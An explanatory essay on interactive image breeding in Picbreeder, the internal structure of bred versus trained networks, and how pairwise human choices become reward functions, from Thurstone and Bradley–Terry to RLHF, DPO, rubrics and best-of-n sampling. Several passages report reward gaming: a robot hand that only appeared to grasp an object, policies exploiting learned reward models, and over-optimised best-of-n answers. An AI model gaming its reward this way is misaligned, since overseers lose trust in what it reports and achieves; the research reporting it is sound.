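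The score rose to 0.62 when Dean and Cheney also used *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Also giving the networks extra wave-like inputs raised it to 0.71. The better measure therefore did not make the search worse, contrary to Woolley and Stanley's prediction, but most of the measured gain came from adjusting the weights more effectively. Dean and Cheney also scored the search with the same measure it was optimising, which favours these results somewhat.

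In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues reproduced the Skull using gradient descent alone, and the copy looks identical. Gradient descent failed on the original bred network, which was irregular, so they rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to give the right colour at every point.

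The Skull was therefore always reachable by a method with a stated target. The failure in 2011 came from the combination of target, measure and search method. But all of these methods need a picture of the result before they start, and gradient descent has one to copy because Picbreeder's users had already bred the Skull.

### The same skull from two networks

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in how the two skull networks work inside. Each neuron in a CPPN has a value at every point of the image, so they could draw its output as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, most of these pictures are irregular patchworks, and the skull becomes symmetrical only at the output.

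Changing a single weight also shows the difference. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they print, but they aimed to show both networks at their best and published the full set. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images.

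They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape shared by the two sides of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each regularity and little interference between mechanisms. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured, entangled kind.

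Kumar and colleagues explain this by the order in which features appeared. The Skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, and they had a face-like layout before the face became a skull. Later changes built on these features. Nothing in gradient descent favored establishing symmetry first, since it could reduce the error by improving the left and right sides separately. Kumar and colleagues add that people may choose good foundations unintentionally, because they find symmetry and regularity beautiful.

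The comparison does not isolate the effect of taste, because the two networks also differ in other ways. The bred network grew from a very small one, while the trained network started at full size with random weights throughout. Kumar and colleagues say they do not know how much NEAT's gradual growth contributed. They suspect that the lack of an objective mattered more, and cite the bloated networks of 2011, which NEAT evolved towards a target. Those networks are weak evidence, because they were of similar size whatever the target. A stronger test would be to examine the internal structure of networks that NEAT had grown towards a target, or to train a network in stages, starting with symmetry.

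Kumar and colleagues also think that large language models may have fractured representations. Their evidence includes a test in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right, but they argue that its internal organisation need not be better, since the trained skull network has a perfect output and is still disorganised inside. That is a fair point, but it means that correct answers cannot count against the hypothesis, and researchers would have to examine the models internally to test it.

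### Mutations that change one feature

Researchers had noticed the orderly structure of Picbreeder's networks several years earlier. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) describes it using the biological term *canalization*, which means that some kinds of variation are made more likely than others. People vary a good deal in height, for instance, but a person's two legs are nearly always about the same length because growth changes them together.

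Huizinga and colleagues wrote a program that slides the weight of one connection from −3 to 3 while the user watches the image. They applied it to the 12 images that users had branched from most often and to one called Spotlight Casting Shadow. In this last image, some connections change only the object, others only its shadow, and others only the spotlight. Still others make the object and its shadow grow together, as they would in a real scene. Mutating one of these weights gives the user a sensible variation to choose.

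They found at least some canalization in every image they examined, but using CPPNs does not automatically produce it. In an image called Dolphin, most connections change the eye, the snout and the background together, and the few descendants that users bred from it are generally poor.

Some of these connections kept their role for many generations. One connection controls only the keyhole in an image of a doorknob. It controls only the object in Spotlight Casting Shadow, which came 61 generations later. After another 35 generations, it controls only the figure in a silhouette of a standing man. No user could have planned this, because the site shows people the images but not what each connection does. Huizinga and colleagues suggest that users favour large, coordinated changes, such as a whole keyhole growing, and that networks capable of such changes are therefore more likely to survive.

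The evidence is limited because the researchers labelled the effects themselves, although paid workers who did not know the hypothesis gave similar labels for the one network they checked. It is also limited because twelve of the images were the most branched on the site, and such images are the most likely to have networks that vary usefully.

Huizinga and colleagues also measured all 9,585 networks in their copy of the database and compared each one with networks grown from the same parent by random additions. The real networks were slightly more modular, meaning that their connections fell more clearly into separate groups. But the correlation between this extra modularity and the number of descendants an image had was only 0.026. For hierarchy, where a few nodes influence many others, it was 0.037. With so many images, even these small correlations are statistically significant, but they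 explain almost none of the variation in how often users branched from an image.

### Whether breeding improves anything

Users' choices on Picbreeder could have improved images in three ways, and the evidence for each is different. A user may get closer to what they like during a single session. Useful structure may build up over many sessions. Images may also get better by a standard that the site's users share.

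Reasonable evidence suggests that users come to like their images more over a session. The site records only that people were satisfied enough to publish, but in Bontrager and colleagues' study, the faces that volunteers judged best tended to come late in a run. A user's taste can also change during a session, as Stanley's did when he saw wheels in an image.

Network size in Picbreeder rises almost perfectly in step with generations, but this would happen whatever people chose, because mutations add nodes and connections and never remove them. The survival of particular parts is better evidence that structure accumulates. Huizinga and colleagues traced a group of nodes that draws a rough face, which first appeared in an image called Ghost Face Spooky. Users bred many different faces from it. Some kept the rough face almost unchanged and varied what surrounded it, and others altered it heavily.

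The evidence for a shared standard is weak. The number of generations behind an image accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Ratings are noisy, since the average published image has only 1.37 of them, and that noise would hide part of any real relationship. But top-rated images, which have 4.4 ratings on average, had hardly more generations behind them than other images. In a sample from one month, users also didn't branch more often from images with longer histories (the correlation was −0.02).

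A user who started from a top-rated image was probably no more likely to produce another than a user who started elsewhere. Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as images overall, but about four times as many users also branched from them, 1.09 on average compared with 0.27. This comparison is rough because one user can branch from the same image several times. In any case, only about 37% of top-rated images had a top-rated parent.

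## How are pairwise choices turned into a reward function?

Developers learn a reward function by looking for scores that would explain all of a person's choices. Decades before anyone trained a robot this way, psychologists and statisticians had worked out how to find such scores, using examples that included handwriting, chess and roast pork.

### Thurstone's scale

People who compare the same two things more than once do not always choose the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure differences between things. In one of his examples, a judge compares specimens of handwriting. A specimen may seem a little better or worse each time the judge looks at it, and the judge prefers whichever of the two seems better at that moment. The better specimen wins nearly every time if the two differ greatly in quality, but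 only slightly more than half the time if they are close. The proportion of wins therefore indicates how far apart they are.

Thurstone spaced his scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal curve. The distance between two specimens is then

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the specimens' scores, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much impressions of each specimen vary, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. *x*₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to its left equals the observed proportion of wins.

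The simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, treats the impressions as uncorrelated and equally variable, and uses their spread as the unit of measurement. The square root then becomes √2, so the distance is √2 · *x*₁₂. If one specimen wins 75% of the time, *x*₁₂ is 0.674 and the specimens are 0.95 units apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rough measurement.

The scale has no natural zero, so the researcher can choose any specimen as the origin. Thurstone later called the scale's unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but said it still allows formal checks of consistency. These checks are possible because there are more observations than unknowns. Ten specimens give 45 proportions, one for each pair, but only nine independent distances, so the researcher can use the remaining proportions to test the scale.

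### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley became interested in the problem through taste tests, in which people judge more easily when they try only a few samples at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same model for chess players in the late 1920s, but Bradley and Terry did not know this when they proposed it.

As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, the model gives each item a positive number π, its "worth". The chance that a person prefers A to B is A's share of their combined worth. The same formula is easier to use with scores *s* that are the logarithms of the worths:

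P(A preferred to B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic curve, often written σ(*s*_A − *s*_B), where σ is a function unrelated to Thurstone's σ₁ and σ₂. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when *s*_A is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2 and 95% when it is higher by 3.

Thurstone's Case V has the same structure but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The two curves have almost the same shape, and Bradley found that the models give very similar results in practice. The logistic version has the convenient property that the odds of A beating C always equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this property is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry formula.

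### Fitting scores to choices

The scores that fit best are those under which the observed choices were most likely. If *w* is the winner and *l* the loser of each comparison, and the comparisons are independent, the likelihood of the data is the product of σ(*s*_w − *s*_l) over all comparisons. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, so programmers minimise the negative logarithm instead:

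loss = −Σ ln σ(*s*_w − *s*_l)

This is also the usual training loss for a reward model. Each small step to reduce it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the loser. Less expected choices therefore cause larger changes. If the model gave the winner a 10% chance, the changes are nine times as large as if it had given the winner a 90% chance.

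Suppose people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 75%. The loss for the first pair is lowest when the model also gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, which means odds of 3 to 1 and a difference in reward of ln 3, or about 1.10. The difference between B and C is the same, so the difference between A and C is about 2.20. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer A to C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% from the same data.

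The scores could be 2.20 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C, or 102.20, 101.10 and 100. Both sets predict the same choices because adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the others, and A could score 2.20 even if all three candidates were terrible.

Fitting can also fail to produce finite scores. If A beat B every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their scores grew. Developers of reward models deal with this by penalizing extreme scores or by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes.

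Bradley works through a real taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. The scores in the last column below are the logarithms of his fitted worths, with version 1's score set to zero.

| Version | Wins | Comparisons | Fitted worth π | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 251 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 261 | 0.519 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 | 0.229 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 | 0.143 | 0.28 |

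Nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 against each other, but the fitted worths imply that tasters would choose version 3 62% of the time. Such comparisons can be inferred as long as a chain of actual comparisons connects all the items.

### Testing whether one scale is enough

People's choices can contradict the 90% prediction in the example of A, B and C. Suppose people compare each pair 100 times and prefer A to B 75 times and B to C 75 times, but A to C only 60 times. No set of scores produces all three rates. The best compromise makes the score gaps between A and B and between B and C about 0.49 each, which predicts 62%, 62% and 73%. Bradley gives a chi-square test that compares predicted and observed choices. Here the result is about 22, and by the usual standard anything above 3.84 is a poor fit, so these choices do not follow a single scale. With fewer than about 17 comparisons per pair,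 the same percentages would pass the test.

The model fit the taste-test data, with a test value of 2.02, well below the limit of 5.99. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits data on food and consumer products. When it does not, he often found that one item had a characteristic the others lacked, which swayed people's choices in every comparison involving that item.

This test requires people to compare the same pairs repeatedly. In reward learning, a person usually sees each pair of clips or texts only once, so there is no observed rate of 60% or 90% to check. Developers can instead set some comparisons aside and measure how well the reward model predicts them. Poor predictions may mean that people's choices do not follow a single scale, or that the model is too simple or has too little data.

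### Early preference-based robots

Bradley and Terry's method gives each item its own score, so it cannot score an item that was in none of the comparisons. A reward model avoids this problem by calculating the score from a description of the item.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), built an early version of this method for robots, with swarms of small robots in mind. An expert may know what a swarm should do but not what each robot should do, and so can't write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its behaviour. The expert can still tell which of two attempts was better.

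Their program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each attempt by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of these fractions. The program fits the weights so that a better attempt scores at least 1 more than a worse one, penalising any exceptions. This differs from Bradley–Terry, which gives people some probability of preferring the lower-scoring candidate.

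Like the methods in the previous section, this one evolves new behaviour. The program mutates the current policy at random and keeps the variant with the best score, which combines a learned measure of the expert's preferences with a bonus for being unlike earlier attempts. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a robot finding a location in a maze and on two robots learning to move in synchrony.

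Random policies usually do nothing interesting, which makes them hard to rank. The researchers therefore first showed the expert a random policy that visited a wide variety of states, alongside the one that differed from it most.

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) also chose more carefully which behaviours to show the expert next. Many sets of weights may agree with the expert's rankings so far. For each behaviour it could show, the program estimates how good the winner would be if the expert preferred the new behaviour to the current best, and if the expert did not. It then shows the behaviour with the highest expected result. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent policies on two standard test problems, a car that has to get up a hill and a simulated cancer treatment.

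*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), by Cheng and colleagues, compares individual actions instead. In a given situation, the program tries each available action, continues from there to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes.

### How Christiano and colleagues' method works

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train neural networks on harder tasks, which involved dozens of moving joints or gave the network only a video game's screen as input. Instead of asking people to compare whole attempts, as Akrour and colleagues had, they asked them to compare clips of one or two seconds, which people could judge in three to five seconds. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times as much human time.

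A person compares two clips at a time. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person declines to compare. People were told to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the robot or player had got into that situation.

**Adding up the reward.** The reward model is a neural network that gives a reward *r* to each moment, based on what the policy observed and did. The program adds these up over the clip to get a total *R*, then puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula:

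P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)))

The person doesn't have to indicate which moment made one clip better. If the person keeps choosing clips that contain a certain movement, the loss falls when the network assigns that movement a higher reward.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The model's predicted chance therefore becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry value plus 0.05, which keeps it between 5% and 95%. This limits the loss from any one comparison to about 3. Without that limit, a single slip on an obvious pair could produce an enormous loss and distort the rewards.

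**Choosing which clips to show.** The program trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averages their rewards. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, uses all three models to predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. For example, if the models give the first clip in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, that pair takes priority over one for which all three predict 50%, because in the second case all three models rate the clips about equally good.

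**Retraining as the policy changes** In the robot tasks, the first quarter of the comparisons came from a policy that moved at random, and the rest arrived during training at a gradually decreasing rate. For the video games, the program fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new kinds of behaviour would have enough influence on it.

The arbitrary constant in the scores could affect what the policy learns. If all clips are the same length, adding 1 to the reward at every moment changes no prediction, but a robot that can end an attempt by falling over would then earn more by staying up longer, whatever else it did. Subtracting 1 would have the opposite effect. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by not letting attempts end early, although they did so to keep the end of an attempt from giving away information about the task.

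### Robots, Atari games and the backflip

The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the policy. This let them measure how much of the known goal the policy could learn from comparisons. They also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training with the true reward |
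| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but often below the true reward |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Stays level much of the time |

On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. People judging Ant were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this turned out to be a good way to teach it to walk. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well.

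Something similar happened in the driving game *Enduro*, which rewards players for passing cars. Beginners hardly ever manage this by chance. People gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their choices did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score. But in *Qbert*, the policy trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

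The evidence from these tasks is limited because each task had only one run with human answers, whereas the other curves average several runs. The contractors also had written rules for each task. For Hopper, they had to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and use height to break ties. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal somebody has already stated, but they don't test whether this works for goals that people can't put into words.

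The backflip and the other two new behaviours are closer to that test. Each took about an hour of human time, but the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the results. The videos are strong evidence that the robot does backflips, but weaker evidence of how well the method would work for someone outside the team with a less obvious aim.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Asking all the questions at the start of training worked badly. In *Pong*, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so the rallies went on forever. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips. Choosing questions by disagreement helped less reliably, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

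New comparisons correct only the mistakes that the person can see. For example, OpenAI's 2017 account of the project describes a robot hand that appeared to grasp an object but did not.

Comparisons also worked better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, even when a program supplied perfect scores. Christiano and colleagues think this is because true rewards vary greatly in size, which makes exact values hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

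The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

### From clips to texts

A language model produces text from a prompt, and a person can compare two texts much as they compare two clips. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts.

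The researchers started with a language model already trained to imitate existing summaries, so evaluators did not have to choose between random strings of words. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy (the model being trained), earlier models and the original human-written summary. Evaluators compared two summaries at a time and picked the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model that gave each summary a single score, then used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to adjust the policy so that its summaries scored well. They could repeat these steps, but collected comparisons in large batches rather than continuously.

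They also added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes. The policy receives

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · ln [π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

where *x* is the post, *y* the summary and *r* the reward model's score. In this formula π no longer stands for worth: π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy writes this summary, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages the policy from producing strange texts that the reward model has never had to score. Human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to the original ones 61% of the time.

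Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, instead of the single comparison they would get from showing two answers. The researchers fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

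Evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They were judging how well the models followed instructions, which the original GPT-3 had not been directly trained to do, so the result does not mean that the smaller model had more knowledge.

These systems have a separate arbitrary constant for each prompt, rather than the single one in Bradley's taste test, because evaluators compare only answers to the same prompt. The loss would stay the same if every answer to one prompt gained 5 points and every answer to another lost 3. The comparisons therefore don't establish that a good poem deserves the same score as a good recipe. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but not the level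 for each prompt.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training with PPO is complicated because the developer has to fit a reward model, generate new texts throughout training and score each one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation depends on the arbitrary constant for each prompt.

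1. For any reward *r* and penalty β, mathematicians can write down the policy that does best. It takes the starting model's probability for each text and multiplies it by e^(*r*/β), so texts with high rewards become more likely:

   π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

   Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1.

2. Rearranging this gives the reward for which a particular policy would be the best one:

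   *r*(*x*, *y*) = β · ln [π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β · ln *Z*(*x*)

3. Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, and *Z*(*x*) cancels out.

4. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model. For a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, it is

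   −ln σ( β · ln [π(*y*_w|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)] − β · ln [π(*y*_l|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)] )

The developer then adjusts the policy to reduce this loss, which makes preferred answers more likely, relative to rejected ones, than they were under the starting model.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people prefer one answer 75% of the time, so the difference in reward should be ln 3, and that β is 0.1. The logarithm of the change in relative probability must then be 10 · ln 3, so the preferred answer must become 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely relative to the other. Small changes to the probabilities of individual words or word fragments can produce this factor, because the probability of a text is the product of those probabilities. If the preferred answer has 100 words or fragments, raising each probability by about 12% is enough.

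Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of Reddit summaries. With the language model GPT-4 as the judge, the method's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO. Stiennon and colleagues also reported 61%, but they used human judges and different models, so the two figures are not comparable.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers had long made little use of direct training on preferences before language models revived interest in it. The method leaves developers without a separate reward model to inspect or to score new texts during training. In its basic form, it also uses a fixed set of comparisons. Collecting all the comparisons at the start led to the endless rallies in *Pong*, and a language model trained on old comparisons may likewise begin to write things that nobody has judged. Developers can reduce this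 risk by collecting new comparisons of texts generated by the latest policy.

### Preferences, automatic checks and rubrics

Robotics researchers are still looking for ways to get more from each minute of a person's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has people compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs. The program arranges videos of a robot's behaviour in a branching diagram, with similar behaviours together, and the user explores the diagram and compares one group with another. The program suggests which groups to compare, but the user can ignore its suggestions, and so has some of the freedom to browse that Picbreeder's users have.

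In simulations of six robot tasks, policies trained this way ended with 69.34% higher returns than policies trained on pairs. In a separate evaluation, experts recorded 86.7% more preferences than they did with pairs. That figure may overstate how much more feedback they gave, because a program could count one choice between two groups of five videos as 25 pairwise preferences. The higher returns are better evidence that the extra preferences were useful, although those returns come from simulations.

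Developers of language models no longer use preferences for some training. Instead, a program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model writes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such checks to train the reasoning of its model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). Its researchers avoided learned reward models for this because they had found that a policy could exploit such models during long training.

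They still needed reward models for requests that no program can check, such as writing or general advice. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps and used both kinds of reward, but they included rewards from preferences only in the final 400 steps, again because training on them for longer led the policy to exploit them.

Written rubrics are useful for some tasks that fall between those with a definite correct answer and those judged only by general preference. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own list of criteria and used a language model to decide which ones an answer meets. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain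 language. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but doesn't ask about medication earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a rubric score of 7 out of 10 is meaningful without a second answer for comparison, and a developer can see why the answer lost marks. But a person or a model has to write the criteria, which brings back part of the problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, defining what makes an answer good. This is easier for one medical question than for answers in general, but a rubric can still omit things its author did not think of.

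Developers also combine the methods. For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI used automatic checks where it could. For more subjective requests, the model compared pairs of its own answers using written rubrics, and these comparisons supplied the reward.

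## How does breeding by hand differ from optimising a learned model of taste?

A person breeding images uses each choice once, to decide which candidates become parents. In reward learning, each choice adjusts a scoring function, which then rates candidates that nobody has looked at. The same number of choices can therefore cover many more candidates, but mistakes in the scoring function can go unnoticed.

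### Where the standard is kept

A breeder's standard stays in the breeder's head and can change at any time. When Stanley noticed wheels in a picture of an alien's face, he could start breeding a car with his next click. A breeder also sees every parent before using it, and Picbreeder lets the breeder return to an earlier generation if a line turns out badly.

A reward model stops changing when its training ends, so if the person's taste changes later, the scores still reflect the old comparisons. Taste can also change during training, but fitting treats all the comparisons as evidence about one set of scores. Someone who prefers faces in the first hundred comparisons and cars in the next hundred will get a compromise that matches neither taste.

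A program can also learn from a person's reactions without trying to identify a lasting standard. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues, 2019) describes Co-Explorer, a program for sound designers, whose software often has dozens of technical settings. Co-Explorer changes these settings step by step, using the designer's positive or negative feedback to decide what to try next. Designers gave an average of 235 pieces of feedback per session, though the number varied widely between them.

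What the program learns is useful only for suggesting where to explore next. Scurto and colleagues did not intend the program to find one best sound or to be reused in later sessions. They point out that a designer who is exploring may have no best sound in mind.

### How much information a choice carries

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much a program can learn from a choice. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 15 images carries at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, so 20 generations carry at most about 78 bits.

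With about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of picks, a person's choices supply at most about 78 bits of information, while specifying every pixel of a 500 by 400 colour image takes 4.8 million bits. The generator has to supply nearly everything else, which is why replacing a CPPN with a GAN changes what people breed so much.

| Choice | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One of two clips | 1 bit |
| One of two clips, or a tie | 1.6 bits |
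| One of 15 images | 3.9 bits |
| Any 1 to 14 of 15 images, as Picbreeder allows | 15 bits |
| A ranking of four texts | 4.6 bits |
| A ranking of nine texts | 18.5 bits |

A ranking of nine texts produces 36 pairwise comparisons but only 18.5 bits of information, because many of the comparisons follow from others. If the first text ranks above the second and the second ranks above the third, the first must also rank above the third.

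Real choices usually carry less information than the maximum. A comparison whose answer is 90% predictable carries 0.47 bits on average. Mistakes reduce the amount further. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even the best comparison carries only 0.71 bits about what the person prefers.

The backflip took 900 comparisons, which carry at most 900 bits. That is over ten times the maximum for 20 single picks on Picbreeder. Reward learning needs more information because its scores have to work for behaviour that nobody has judged, while the breeder only has to recognise the best of the 15 images on the screen.

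### Best-of-*n* selection

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest way to combine the two methods. A generator produces *n* candidates, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. This is like one generation of breeding with the reward model in the person's place, except that the program doesn't breed new candidates from the winner.

A standard formula limits how far this selection can move the generator's output from what it would otherwise produce. It uses the KL divergence, the measure of distance between distributions that also appears in the RLHF penalty:

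KL ≤ ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula comes from where the winner would rank among all possible candidates. Let *u* be a candidate's rank, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best.

1. An ordinary candidate is equally likely to have any rank.
2. The best of *n* is *n* · *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as an ordinary candidate to have rank *u*.
3. The logarithm of that ratio is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*.
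4. For the winner, ln *u* averages −1/*n*. Substituting this gives the formula.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same result with a slightly different calculation. For *n* = 15, the limit is 2.71 − 0.93, or about 1.77 nats, which is 2.6 bits after dividing by ln 2.

Researchers often treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. The paper's counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-*n* can at most produce the better one every time, which is a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, however large *n* is. The formula is nearly exact when *n* samples are unlikely to contain the same output twice, as with long texts.

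Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of *n* candidates beats a fresh candidate at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time on the same score. With *n* = 15 this is 94%, because the fresh candidate has a one in 16 chance of being the best of all 16.

The limit grows slowly, by about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) each time *n* increases tenfold. Breeding can move much further with the same number of candidates, because each batch starts from the previous winner. Suppose a user with an unchanging taste looks at 300 images. Picking the best from one batch of 300 shifts the output by at most 6.8 bits. Picking the best of 15 in each of 20 generations can shift it by up to 51 bits, compared with picking at random in each generation. The shift is only useful if children inherit what the user liked about their parents, but its size shows why breeders can reach images that almost never appear in a random batch.

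Best-of-*n* depends on the generator producing good candidates reasonably often, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out. A language model usually produces good summaries often enough, but random CPPNs rarely produce anything like a skull.

### How hard each method can optimise

A person working alone tires after 10 or 20 generations, which limits how far breeding can go in any direction. A reward model can score a million candidates without anyone looking at them. This makes it powerful, but it also has to score candidates unlike those it learned from. In the Atari experiments, for instance, 5,500 comparisons covered at most 11,000 clips. The best of a million candidates may have features that none of those clips had.

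Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-*n* is as good as any method at producing answers that win comparisons, provided that *n* is well chosen and the reward model agrees with the true ranking on most pairs of typical outputs. If *n* is too large, best-of-*n* starts picking poor answers that the reward model scores highly.

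Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems from three language models and used a separate reward model to choose among them. As *n*, the number of answers it chose from, increased, the score of the chosen answer kept rising but its accuracy peaked and then fell, so the score alone was not enough to choose the best *n*. They instead choose *n* using a record of how good earlier answers really were, and one of their rules returns to *n* = 1 unless a larger number is reliably better.

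A breeder would notice many such failures immediately, because every parent appears on the screen. But the breeder could still miss flaws that aren't visible in the picture, as with the game levels that looked normal but were impossible to finish.

### One result or many

Optimising a fixed score tends to reduce variety. As *n* grows, best-of-*n* sampling more often returns the highest-scoring possible output. Training a policy has a similar effect if the KL penalty is weak.

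Suppose a model is equally likely to give two answers, and the reward model scores one of them higher by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer that answer 73% of the time. If the penalty β is 1, the best policy also gives that answer 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, the best policy gives it more than 99.99% of the time, even though people would prefer the other answer in more than a quarter of comparisons.

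A single breeding session can also lose variety. Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers spent much of a session looking at near-copies of a shoe. Picbreeder's variety comes mostly from branching.

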